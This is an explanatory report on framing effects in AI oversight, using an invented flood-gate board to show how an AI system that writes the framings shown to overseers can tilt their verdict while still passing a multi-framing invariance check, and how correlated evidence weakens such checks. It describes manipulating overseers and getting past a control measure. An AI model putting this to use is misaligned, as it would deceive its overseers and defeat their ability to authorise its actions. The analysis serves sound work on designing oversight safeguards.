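# How an AI system that chooses the framings shown to its overseers can steer their verdicts and still pass a framing check

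## Framing effects and the check that uses several framings

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by the way a choice is described, when the facts of the choice stay the same. Framing effects matter for AI oversight because people who approve or block an AI system's proposal usually work from a description of it, which the system itself often writes. This report calls the system that describes a decision the presenter, the person or panel who judges it the overseer, and their judgement the verdict. One safeguard is to show the overseer several descriptions of the same facts and trust the verdict only if it barely changes between them. This safeguard can fail when the presenter also picks the descriptions, because it can pick ones that all push the verdict the same way, or ones that differ only in ways nobody reacts to.

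### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from a classroom questionnaire. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it.

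One group of 152 people read the outcomes described as lives saved. Under the first programme "200 people will be saved"; the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die; the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme, and the other 78 percent chose the gamble.

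If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both versions, and so is the gamble. Changing only the wording shifted the share of people who chose the certain programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so training in working with numbers does not obviously protect an overseer.

Different students answered the two versions in that experiment, so nobody contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that the inconsistency persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents were typically puzzled when shown their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure thing in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

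### Why a gain or loss wording changes the choice

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The "saved" wording sets that point at all 600 people dying, so each survivor counts as a gain, while the "die" wording sets it at nobody dying, so each death counts as a loss. For both gains and losses, people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the step from 0 to 200 feels bigger than the step from 400 to 600. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 for certain would then have a value of about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 a value of about 8.2, so people would choose the certain option. Losing 400 for certain would feel like a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance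 of losing 600 like a loss of about 16.3, so they would choose the gamble.

The theory also includes loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. In one sample of undergraduates that Kahneman and Tversky describe, most would not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30. Loss aversion matters when the wording determines whether people see a difference as a gain or a loss, as it usually does when they compare a new arrangement with an old one. It does not produce the reversal in the disease problem, because it makes both options in the "die" version worse in the same proportion.

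### How sturdy the effect is

The effect is real, though probably smaller than the 1981 figures suggest. In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested 13 psychological effects, including the one in the disease problem, on 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). Gaines (2025) reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that the combined estimate was between 53 and 67 percent of the original size (a 99 percent confidence interval).

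Gaines had tested a version about COVID-19 restrictions on a survey sample of 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. He found a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, too small to distinguish from chance. His "saved" wording also repeated the figure of 600, which may have made it easier to see that the two options were equal. Most of the other pandemic-era replications he collected found effects at least as large as the 2014 estimate, but none as large as the original.

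A published effect size is a poor guide to how much a given wording will sway a given panel on a given day. An organisation has to try several wordings on its overseers to find out whether their verdict depends on the wording.

### The invariance check

In decision theory, invariance is the requirement that preferences not depend on how the options are described. Kahneman and Tversky propose a practical version: if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see each version separately. They consider invariance essential to rational choice, but conclude from their evidence that it is "psychologically unfeasible".

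To get a single neutral description of a problem, Kahneman and Tversky considered a rule that converts every version into one standard representation. Business schools teach such a rule when they tell students to think in total assets and ignore gains and losses. The rule is hard to follow, and outside finance it is often unclear what the standard representation would be. A public-health decision could be described in terms of overall mortality, mortality from disease, or deaths from the particular disease at issue, and each of these is itself a framing. Their more modest advice was to test how robust a preference is by deliberately framing the problem in more than one way.

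The invariance check turns that advice into a rule for accepting or rejecting verdicts. An invented case shows how it runs. A city board must decide whether an automated system may operate the city's flood gates without a human confirming each operation. The board gives the request a rating from 0 to 100, and approval needs at least 50. The fact sheet holds three facts:

- The automated system keeps the city dry in 92 of 100 severe storms.
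- Present operation keeps it dry in 85 of 100.
- When the automated system fails, the failure is harder to reverse.

The check then has five steps.

1. Fix the facts. The fact sheet is closed before anyone starts on the wording, so that a later difference between two ratings cannot come from a difference in content.
2. Write several equivalent framings. A framing is one particular description of the decision, and two framings are equivalent if a reader could derive the same decision-relevant facts from each (researchers dispute how strictly to take this, even for the disease problem). All the equivalent framings that the board could have seen make up the pool. The few that it does see are the framing set, which in this case has four members.
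3. Collect a verdict on each framing. The same people can rate all four, with other business in between, or four comparable panels can rate one each. The first design risks that people remember their earlier rating and repeat it for the sake of consistency. The second mixes differences between wordings with differences between panels.
4. Compare the spread with the tolerance. The spread is the highest rating minus the lowest. The tolerance is the largest difference that the check still accepts, here 5 points. It has to be above zero because people rarely give exactly the same number twice, even to the same text.
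5. Accept or escalate. If the spread is within the tolerance, the average of the four ratings stands as the board's verdict. If it is larger, nobody acts on the ratings, and the case goes to some slower procedure, such as a hearing or a second panel.

Suppose the four ratings are 43, 46, 44 and 47. The spread is 4, so the check accepts the average, 45, as the verdict, and the board turns the request down. If the ratings had been 41, 44, 46 and 52, the spread would have been 11, and the check would have sent the case on. The average would still have been below 50, but the framing rated 52 would have won approval by itself.

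If the board could rate every framing in the pool, its ratings would average 45, meaning that it is mildly opposed over the whole range of fair descriptions. In practice nobody would have time to collect this figure, but the example includes it so that the result of the check can be compared with it.

### What a pass is meant to show

The check is meant to establish whether the verdict is the overseer's own. If the rating stays the same when the wording changes, then the wording did not produce it, which leaves the facts and the overseer's own values and judgement. A pass is supposed to justify that conclusion, and therefore the use of the verdict as an authorisation.

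Economists have a formal version of the same inference. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that vary with features of the situation unrelated to what people want, such as which option is the default or which comes first in a list. Their "consistency principle" is the assumption that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option. In one of their examples, a company wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out to refuse. Those two figures cannot both measure what customers want. But under the consistency principle, a customer who would keep her data private under either policy does want privacy. Goldin and Reck add that the principle fails where people make the same mistake under every observed frame.

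The overseer may also have had no prior view for the wording to disturb. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic describes a main theme of two decades of decision research as the finding that people often construct their preferences when they are asked about them. A board that has never thought about unattended flood gates may well be in that position. The check can still test whether the board reaches roughly the same verdict from each description it sees, but it cannot uncover a verdict the members already held.

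### Why the presenter often writes the framings

The five steps leave open who writes the framings, and the practical pressures all favour having the presenter do it. A careful human writer might need a day to produce four accurate descriptions of one decision that carry the same facts, while a language model can draft dozens in minutes. If the board rules on many requests a week, or a storm season is coming, the delay matters as much as the expense. The presenter is also likely to know the case best. In the flood-gate example, it may have run the storm simulations itself, and an outside writer would have to ask it what the figures mean before describing them.

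The presenter's choice of framing does no harm as long as the presenter is indifferent to the verdict, or wants the overseer to reach the one they would reach on reflection. Its clumsy wordings will then tend to err in both directions. The choice becomes harmful when the presenter's aims differ from the overseer's, which can happen without anything like malice. If developers train a system partly on whether its proposals are approved, they reward it for whatever descriptions get proposals approved.

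Interested parties chose framings long before AI systems did. Tversky and Kahneman retell a case from the economist Richard Thaler, in which lawmakers were debating whether shops could pass the costs of credit-card purchases on to customers. Card industry representatives asked that the difference between the cash and credit prices be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". The two prices are the same under either label. But a surcharge is a loss measured from the lower price, while a missed discount is a forgone gain measured from the higher one, and consumers accept a missed discount more readily.

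Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with a definite preference are normally unaware of the other frames they could have seen and of how those frames would have affected their choice. Framing has more influence when people are unsure what they want. The method of asking can then become a major force in shaping the values they express, according to *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring values. An invariance check would have helped with the card labels by showing the public both. It stops the presenter from showing only one favourable description, but a presenter that writes the framing set still decides which four descriptions the board compares.

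The AI system can choose among many framings of the flood-gate request, because they can differ on at least five dimensions and the fact sheet allows more than one version on each.

| Dimension | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome wording | The city stays dry in 92 of 100 severe storms, against 85 now | The city floods in 8 of 100 severe storms, against 15 now |
| Comparison point | Results measured from present operation: 7 storms in 100 better | Results measured from a perfect record: 8 storms in 100 short of it, where present operation falls 15 short |
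| Order | Storm figures first, difficulty of reversing failures last | Difficulty of reversing failures first, storm figures last |
| Names | "System A" | "The Northgate controller" |
| Typography | A paragraph in a serif typeface | A bulleted list in a sans-serif typeface |

The entries are fragments. A full framing would combine one version from each row and still contain all three facts. Two versions per row already make 32 framings. The work on reference points suggests that the first two rows would move the board's rating more than the last one, but this is a guess until someone tests it on this board.

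## When two framings are equivalent

Most framing experiments use a standard of equivalence much like the flood-gate board's. Critics object that this standard treats some descriptions as equivalent even though they give readers different information. If the critics are right about a pair of framings, a board that rates the two differently has made no mistake, and the invariance check rejects a sound verdict. But a very strict standard would leave the board with few framings to compare.

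### Three grades of equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. "The city stays dry in 92 of 100 severe storms" and "the city floods in 8 of 100" are equivalent because the city either floods or stays dry in every storm. "Seven storms in 100 better than present operation" is not equivalent to either, because it would also be true if the automated system kept the city dry in 60 of 100 storms and present operation did so in 53. An equivalent framing can include it only alongside a figure that establishes how often the city floods or stays dry.

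Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a further requirement, information equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. A board that reads "floods in 8 of 100" may suspect that the writer thinks 8 is a lot. If that suspicion is reasonable and bears on the decision, the "dry" and "floods" wordings carry different information even though they are logically equivalent.

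The overseer is the one to judge whether two framings are equally relevant to the decision. According to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), Kahneman and Tversky eventually adopted a test of this kind, in which the decision-maker considers both versions and judges whether the differences justify different choices. A board member might say that the word "floods" reminded her of people in basement flats, and stand by two different ratings even though she had learned nothing new. She would probably not defend rating a system differently because one version called it "System A" and the other "the Northgate controller".

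People disagree about such cases more than Kahneman and Tversky's remarks about puzzled respondents suggest. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Frisch (1993) on people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one, 69 percent of them said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same; in the other, 47 percent did. An organisation cannot assume that its overseers will regard a pair of framings as equally relevant. It can ask them only by showing them both framings side by side, and after that they can no longer rate each one independently.

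### Other ways for a presenter to influence a verdict

A presenter can also influence the board by withholding facts, limiting the options or stressing some considerations over others. For example, it could leave out that failures of the automated system are harder to reverse. All four framings could omit this fact and still receive nearly identical ratings. The presenter could also ask the board to choose between unattended operation and the present arrangement, without mentioning that the system could act alone only when no operator answers within five minutes. The board would then never consider that compromise, however fairly the two options were worded.

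Emphasis framing is harder to separate from a choice of wording. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* explains that it stresses different, equally true aspects of a topic and need not convey the same information. One account of the flood-gate request might focus on the homes that stay dry, and another on who is responsible if a gate opens at the wrong time. Both could be accurate, but a reader could not derive either from the other.

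Closing the fact sheet before anyone starts drafting rules out the obvious cases, but a framing could still include all three facts while giving two paragraphs to the storm figures and half a sentence to the difficulty of reversing failures. Limits on length and position would help, though any line between order and emphasis will be somewhat arbitrary.

### Why a choice of wording carries information

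The case for information equivalence starts from how people learn facts in conversation. A listener learns that a speaker chose to put the fact in a certain way, and speakers rarely choose at random. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, express this in probabilities. Let C be some background condition, and let A and B be two logically equivalent wordings. If speakers are more likely to use A when C holds than when it does not, Bayes' rule implies

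P(C | speaker used A) > P(C | speaker used B).

If C matters to the choice, a rational listener should respond differently to A and B.

One of their 2006 experiments measured how speakers choose between framings. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white one. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of the people whose die had one black side described the result as black three times out of six. Only 36 percent of those whose die had five black sides did so. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected, which was black for the die with one black side and white for the die with five.

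Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely and hears "black three times out of six". She should put the probability that the die has one black side at about 70 percent, or 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36). If the speaker mentions white instead, she should put it at about 21 percent, assuming everyone who did not mention black mentioned white. She is right to react differently to the two reports even though they are logically equivalent.

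Listeners pick up on such habits. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty one and had them pour water from one to the other. Participants were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". The reference point here is whatever the speaker treats as normal. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* points out that it is unrelated to the reference point in prospect theory.

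Wording can also reveal an attitude. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either outstanding or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases. They were much more likely to describe the outstanding team by its successes.

The flood-gate fact sheet partly addresses this leak by including the present figure of 85 in 100, so the board need not guess from the wording whether 92 is high. But the board may still take a favourable wording as a recommendation.

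That inference works in ordinary conversation because speakers tend to use favourable wordings for things that are good. It fails when an interested party chooses the wording. A presenter that wants approval would write "stays dry in 92 of 100" whether it thought the system excellent or mediocre, so the wording is evidence of what the presenter wants and hardly any evidence about the flood gates. A board member who knows this can reasonably discount the wording, but one who does not will mistake it for a sincere recommendation. A rational overseer may therefore rate a system differently under two logically equivalent framings, so a gap between her ratings does not prove that she reasoned badly.

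Preliminary experiments by Sher and McKenzie suggest that people's preferences show in their wording. Participants read the options in the disease problem, stated with both the number saved and the number dying, said which programme they preferred, and then described both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble.

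Leakage may still not explain the framing effect in the disease problem. Each version of the problem uses the same type of wording for both programmes, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that a speaker who uses "saved" for both gives listeners a reason to favour the certain one. Even in simpler cases, people may not be drawing the inference that would justify their reaction. Leong (2017) describes rival accounts in which "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat", or prompts people to think of a product's good points first, and either reaction would be an ordinary bias.

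Leakage also depends on someone choosing the wording. McKenzie and colleagues note that frames carry no such information in experiments that assign them at random. If the flood-gate board knew that a lottery had picked the wording, logically equivalent framings would come much closer to information equivalence.

### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel (2014) questioned whether the two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent for the people who read them. He argued that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, so it makes sense to prefer it only in the first. In one of his experiments, with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, Mandel asked subjects how they understood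 the numbers, and 64 percent chose "at least".

If the "at least" reading fully explains the effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, disputes that the effect is merely linguistic, and other researchers have called Mandel's comparison inconclusive. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar framing effects occur with gambles for money, where people would not plausibly read the sums as "at least" amounts. Mandel's survey shows that many readers do not take the numbers as exact, but it does not show that this causes most of the effect.

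The descriptions also differ in completeness. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the certain option states only part of its outcome, either the 200 saved or the 400 dead, while the gamble states both of its possible outcomes. When Kühberger (1995) completed the certain option to read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the framing effect disappeared.

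For the flood gates, a writer can deal with both problems by stating that the city stays dry in exactly 92 storms and floods in exactly 8. But once every framing pairs every figure with its complement, outcomes no longer have separate favourable and unfavourable wordings. This gives the presenter one fewer way to influence the board, but it also means the check can no longer vary one of the things most likely to expose an unstable verdict.

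### When reacting to a framing is rational

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that some framing effects are rational, basing his case on conflicts between values. A standard example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. In McKenzie and colleagues' summary of the argument, a rational person in such a conflict views the choice from each perspective and thinks critically about what the perspectives share and where they differ. If the conflict remains, the student may lean towards leaving when he frames the choice as a duty to society and towards staying when he frames it as a duty to his mother. On this view, his changing preference can reflect an ability that rational choice requires. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to explain the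 disease problem.

McKenzie and colleagues make the less ambitious argument that rational people need not have a complete ranking of their options. A buyer may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which she would be indifferent between buying it and not. Similarly, a board member's values might support any rating of the flood-gate request between 42 and 55. If she rates it 44 under one framing and 53 under another, neither rating is a mistake.

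Probably the strongest objection to Bermúdez's article, made in one of the commentaries published with it, is that a person may evaluate the options reasonably from a reference point that was itself set by a biased process. In oversight, the presenter's choice of wording can be such a process. Bermúdez's ideal decision-maker also moves between perspectives herself, which is hard for a board that sees only the framings a presenter has written.

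The invariance check is still useful despite both arguments. The board member could rationally give 44 or 53, but whether her rating reaches the 50 needed for approval depends on the wording. That is enough reason not to treat her rating as an authorisation.

### A hard case: relative and absolute risk

If a risk falls from *p* to *q*, the absolute reduction is *p* − *q*, and the relative reduction is (*p* − *q*)/*p*. The automated system would lower the number of floods per 100 severe storms from 15 to 8, which is an absolute reduction of 7 floods per 100 severe storms and a relative reduction of 47 percent. Neither figure can be calculated from the other alone.

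| Floods per 100 severe storms now | With the automated system | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 7 in 100 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 in 100 | 47% |
| 50 | 43 | 7 in 100 | 14% |

A board that reads only "47 percent fewer floods" cannot tell the first row from the second, and one that reads only "7 fewer floods per 100 storms" cannot tell the first from the third. If the board also knows the baseline of 15 floods per 100 storms, it can calculate all the other figures from either description, so the two become logically equivalent.

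Even with the baseline, the formats are not equally persuasive. The same improvement raises the number of dry storms from 85 to 92, or about 8 percent. A presenter can therefore correctly report either "47 percent fewer floods" or "8 percent more dry storms".

It is also not obvious which format suits the decision. If the city has two severe storms a year, a reduction of 7 in 100 means about one fewer flood every seven years. Some members may find that description the most useful. But that description depends on the frequency of severe storms, which is not on the fact sheet, so it is equivalent to the others only if the board adds the frequency to the sheet and to every framing.

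### Who decides what counts as equivalent

A presenter gains considerable influence over the verdict if it also decides which descriptions are equivalent. For example, it can accept a framing as equivalent even though the framing adds a suggestion. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, and in the other boys did just as well as girls. The researchers then asked which group was naturally more skilled, and later which part of the report had most influenced the answer.

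Most participants cited the sentences comparing girls with boys. Of those who did not, 77 percent chose boys when the report compared girls to boys, and 35 percent did when it compared boys to girls. The gap was smaller among those who cited the sentences, at 51 percent against 29. Holmes and colleagues explain that readers treat the group named second as the standard for the other. People who were better at spotting this implication were also more likely to judge the second group superior, so careful reading does not reliably prevent the effect.

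The flood-gate figures can be framed in a similar pair of ways: "present operation floods the city nearly twice as often as the automated system" and "the automated system floods the city about half as often as present operation". The first may lead the board to treat the automated system as the standard. Nobody has tested this, but a presenter that expected this effect could still allow the first sentence because the arithmetic is the same.

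The presenter can also exclude an unfavourable framing as "not equivalent". It could cite Sher and McKenzie to argue that "the city floods in 8 of 100" hints at disapproval and so carries different information from the "dry" wording. The same argument would count against the "dry" wording, but a presenter that rules on one framing at a time can apply this strict standard to unfavourable framings and a lax one to the rest.

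An organisation can prevent this by choosing one standard before drafting starts, and logical equivalence is the practical choice. People can usually judge it by inspection, whereas information equivalence requires empirical study of how speakers choose their words, as Sher and McKenzie point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*. No board could run such a study for every request.

### The derivability test

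To apply the logical standard, the organisation can require that each framing follow from the fact sheet, and the fact sheet from each framing. Two people who did not write the framings can check this.

1. One person takes each claim in the framing and finds the facts on the sheet that entail it. If there are none, the claim has to go.
2. The other, who has not seen the sheet, tries to write it out from the framing alone. If a fact is missing or altered, the framing fails.

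"The proven automated system keeps the city dry in 92 of 100 severe storms" fails the first step because nothing on the sheet supports "proven". "The automated system would cut floods by 47 percent" passes the first step but fails the second, because the reader cannot work out from it that floods would fall from 15 in 100 severe storms to 8. A framing that gives both of those figures and adds that failures of the automated system are harder to reverse passes both steps.

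The test does not detect information leakage. The "nearly twice as often" sentence would pass if the framing also contained the figures and the fact about failures. A framing that put that fact in a subordinate clause at the end would also pass. The test also misses the effect of names. Calling the system "Floodguard" may make it sound safer, but the name contains no claim that anyone could check against the sheet.

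Vaguely worded facts also weaken the test. "Harder to reverse" could mean an extra hour of work or a gate that stays open for the rest of the storm, and a framing that suggests either might pass. Whoever writes the sheet can fix this by stating how long a reversal takes. But if the presenter also writes the sheet, it can leave out an awkward fact, and the framings will still match the sheet.

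## What passing the check shows, and what it does not

When the flood-gate board's four ratings lie within 5 points of each other, the organisation treats their average as the board's own view. That step relies on three premises:

1. The verdict stayed nearly the same across the framing set.
2. The framing set varied the things that could have moved the verdict.
3. The shifts in the framing set average about zero, a shift being how far one framing moves the verdict up or down.

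The conclusion is that the verdict does not depend on the wording.

The check measures only the spread of the ratings, so it tests only the first premise. An organisation that lets the presenter choose the framings trusts that presenter both to vary what matters and to balance favourable wordings against unfavourable ones.

### A model of the ratings

Let v(f) be the rating that the board gives under framing f. Then

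v(f) = m + s(f) + e(f).

Here m is the board's average verdict over the reference distribution, which weights all the framings in the pool. For now, the weights are equal, so m is 45. The shift of framing f is s(f), and e(f) is noise, the small variation that would appear even if the board rated the same text twice. The shifts average zero over the reference distribution by definition, but they may not average zero over the four framings the board sees. The lean of the set is the average shift over those four.

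The difference between the ratings of two framings f and g is

v(f) − v(g) = s(f) − s(g) + e(f) − e(g).

Suppose all the framings in the set share a shift L, so that s(f) = L + d(f), where d(f) is particular to f. Then s(f) − s(g) = d(f) − d(g), so L cancels. It also cancels from the spread, which is a difference between two ratings. But L remains in the average of the four ratings, the number the organisation acts on.

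Three framing sets, with the noise left out, show how spread and lean come apart:

| Ratings | Spread | Result of the check | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, 46, 44, 47 | 4 | Pass | 45 | 0 |
| 55, 56, 54, 55 | 2 | Pass | 55 | +10 |
| 35, 41, 49, 55 | 20 | Fail | 45 | 0 |

With ratings of 55, 56, 54 and 55, the smallest spread in the table, the board approves a request that it opposes on average over the pool. The ratings from 35 to 55 fail the check, although their average is exactly right. The average is accurate when the shifts balance, whether or not the ratings agree. If the set varied what matters, though, agreement suggests that no single framing would have reversed the decision.

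Adding framings does not solve the problem. If forty framings each shifted the rating by 10 points in the same direction, the average would still be about 55, and the extra ratings would only reduce the noise around that wrong number.

Spread is informative about lean if someone draws the framings at random. When shifts follow a bell curve, the spread of four random draws averages about twice the standard deviation of the shifts. A spread of 2 would then suggest that framings across the whole pool typically move the verdict by about a point, and an average 10 points from m would be very unlikely. The same four ratings would be poor evidence about lean if an interested presenter had selected the framings.

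### What the average means for a board with no prior view

The board may construct its preference when asked, as Slovic's work with Sarah Lichtenstein suggests. In that case, it has no hidden opinion of 45 for the wording to distort, although the model may seem to assume one.

In that case, 45 is still the average rating the board would give if it saw the request afresh under each description in the pool. The organisation can no longer call 45 the board's real opinion, but it can still say that the presenter's selection produced a rating 10 points above that average.

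Constructed preferences can also look orderly. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) discusses coherent arbitrariness, in which an irrelevant cue, such as a number mentioned beforehand, affects what people choose, but their choices are consistent with each other as long as the cue stays the same. In the paper's example, a person divides a budget between two goods, and the cue changes how much weight she gives to one of them. Each cue leads to a different purchase, and her choices don't show that one purchase is better for her than another. If all four flood-gate framings contained the same cue, the board could be perfectly consistent across them even if it had no view before reading the first.

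### Why "steered" needs a reference distribution

Economists who study choices that vary with framing have mostly avoided averages. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice as depending on the available options, A, and the frame, f. They rank x above y only if the person picks x over y under every frame, much like Goldin and Reck's consistency principle. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar rule, under which a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

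Whether approval ranks above refusal depends on which framings the analyst includes. Suppose the board would approve the flood-gate request under some framings in the pool and refuse it under others. If the analyst includes the whole pool, both rules leave approval and refusal unranked. But if the analyst includes only the four framings rated 54 to 56, the board approves under all of them, and approval ranks above refusal.

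Bernheim and Rangel use the term "welfare-relevant domain" for the set of choice situations that count in judging a person's welfare. They allow an analyst to remove situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but want each removal explicitly justified, using objective criteria where possible. A presenter that selects the framing set also removes situations, but doesn't have to justify any removal.

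A pool of framings can also be too broad. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer assigns each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the product with the highest score. Enough advertising can make her buy any product, so a list of everything she might buy, with no record of the advertising, would contain no information about her weights. Similarly, if the pool is so broad that any verdict could result from some framing in it, the organisation learns very little from finding that both verdicts are possible.

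Both rules also either include a framing or exclude it. To say that a set of framings steered the verdict by 10 points, the organisation also needs a weight for each framing, which the reference distribution supplies. Suppose the board's ratings average 50 under framings that count dry storms and 40 under framings that count floods. With equal weights, m is 45, and the ratings of 55, 56, 54 and 55 lean by 10 points. But if city officials would naturally write about dry storms 80 percent of the time, and the organisation weights the framings accordingly, m is 48 and the same ratings lean by 7 points.

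Neither weighting is obviously correct. Equal weights are simple, but whoever writes the most framings can manipulate the result. If a pool of ten framings averages 45 and the presenter adds ten close variants that average 55, the pool average rises to 50. Weights based on what independent writers would produce are harder to manipulate, but they reflect those writers' habits. Either way, the organisation has to set the weights before anyone sees a rating, because afterwards it could find weights that make almost any set of framings look balanced.

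### When agreement counts as evidence

Scientists also rely on results that stay the same when the method changes, which philosophers of science call robustness analysis. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended it for simplified models that each contain some false assumption, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that if models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of those assumptions.

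Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out an argument for this by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, independently of the others, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. Four methods that each mislead us one time in five would all do so together only once in 625 cases. But if a single fault can affect all four at once, the probability could be as high as one in five.

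Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, because his method requires them to share a biological assumption. *Robustness Analysis*, a reply to their criticism, reports that they also called robustness analysis a nonempirical form of confirmation. This second objection has little force against the invariance check, since each of the board's ratings is a new observation. The first applies directly, because equivalent framings share all their facts by design. A rating of 55 under one framing therefore makes a similar rating under the next more likely, even when nobody is manipulating anything.

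Schupbach agrees that independence is the wrong way to understand what makes a set of tests diverse, but he still thinks robustness can support a conclusion. His main example is Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, and then with powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments had nearly everything in common, including the water and the way the particles were suspended, so many faults could have affected all of them. The minerals were still informative because they could rule out a particular rival explanation. If a vital force had been moving the grains, the mineral particles should have stayed still.

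On this account, agreement between two tests counts as evidence when they differ in a way that would have made them disagree if a rival explanation were true. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach credits Paul Horwich with the idea that diverse evidence is valuable because it eliminates competing hypotheses. The account is still debated, and Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that it has limits when the agreement is between models. The board's case is closer to Brown's, because in both someone changes one feature and observes what happens.

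Suppose the board rates the request at 55. The members may favour unattended operation on these facts, or they may be reacting to descriptions that count dry storms. Under either explanation, they would give another 55 if the presenter changed the typeface, so that result would not help to decide between them. If the second explanation were true, the rating should be lower when the description counts floods, so a 55 under that wording would be evidence against it, even if the two framings shared every other sentence. The organisation needs a framing set built from a list of rival explanations, with a pair of framings for each that would get different ratings if that explanation were true.

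Varying more features does not rule out one rival explanation, that the presenter tried many framings and kept those with high ratings. In that case the ratings will agree however many features the chosen framings vary, because a favourable version of one feature can make up for an unfavourable version of another. Only a framing that the presenter did not select could expose this.

### Evidence that comes from one source

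Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a closely related problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents produce much of the evidence on whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. They imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, the combined evidence looks strong. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave, the true risk is much higher than the combined evidence suggests. This can happen even when no individual paper is wrong and the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

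Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of this correlation, and each has a counterpart in the flood-gate case. First, the agents share training and internal parameters, just as the four framings share a source when one language model writes them all. Second, the human reviewers share biases, as the members of one board may. Third, the research process relies on common assumptions and methods, much as every framing relies on the same fact sheet.

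The effect on the board's average is easy to calculate. If the shift of each framing has variance σ² and any two shifts have correlation ρ, the average of n shifts has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The variance of the average shift is 0.25σ² for four independent framings and 0.85σ² for four framings whose shifts have a correlation ρ of 0.8. The four correlated framings are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, which makes their average less trustworthy. Correlation also makes the check easier to pass, because the ratings are more alike. The variance of the difference between two shifts is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which at ρ = 0.8 is a fifth of its value for independent framings.

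Looking for correlations between pairs of framings would not catch every problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if you toss two coins and record a third result as "heads" only when they match, any two of the three results look like independent coin tosses, but together they determine the third.

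They also consider having an agent select a few key papers, so that humans have less evidence to combine and the correlations are simpler. The humans then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Similarly, when a presenter selects four framings from a large pool, the board has less to combine but has to trust the presenter's judgement about which framings matter.

### When the overseer repeats an earlier answer

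So far, each rating in the model has been a fresh reaction to one framing. If the same people rate all four framings and partly repeat their first answer, their ratings will agree even if the framing set is well balanced and varies everything that matters.

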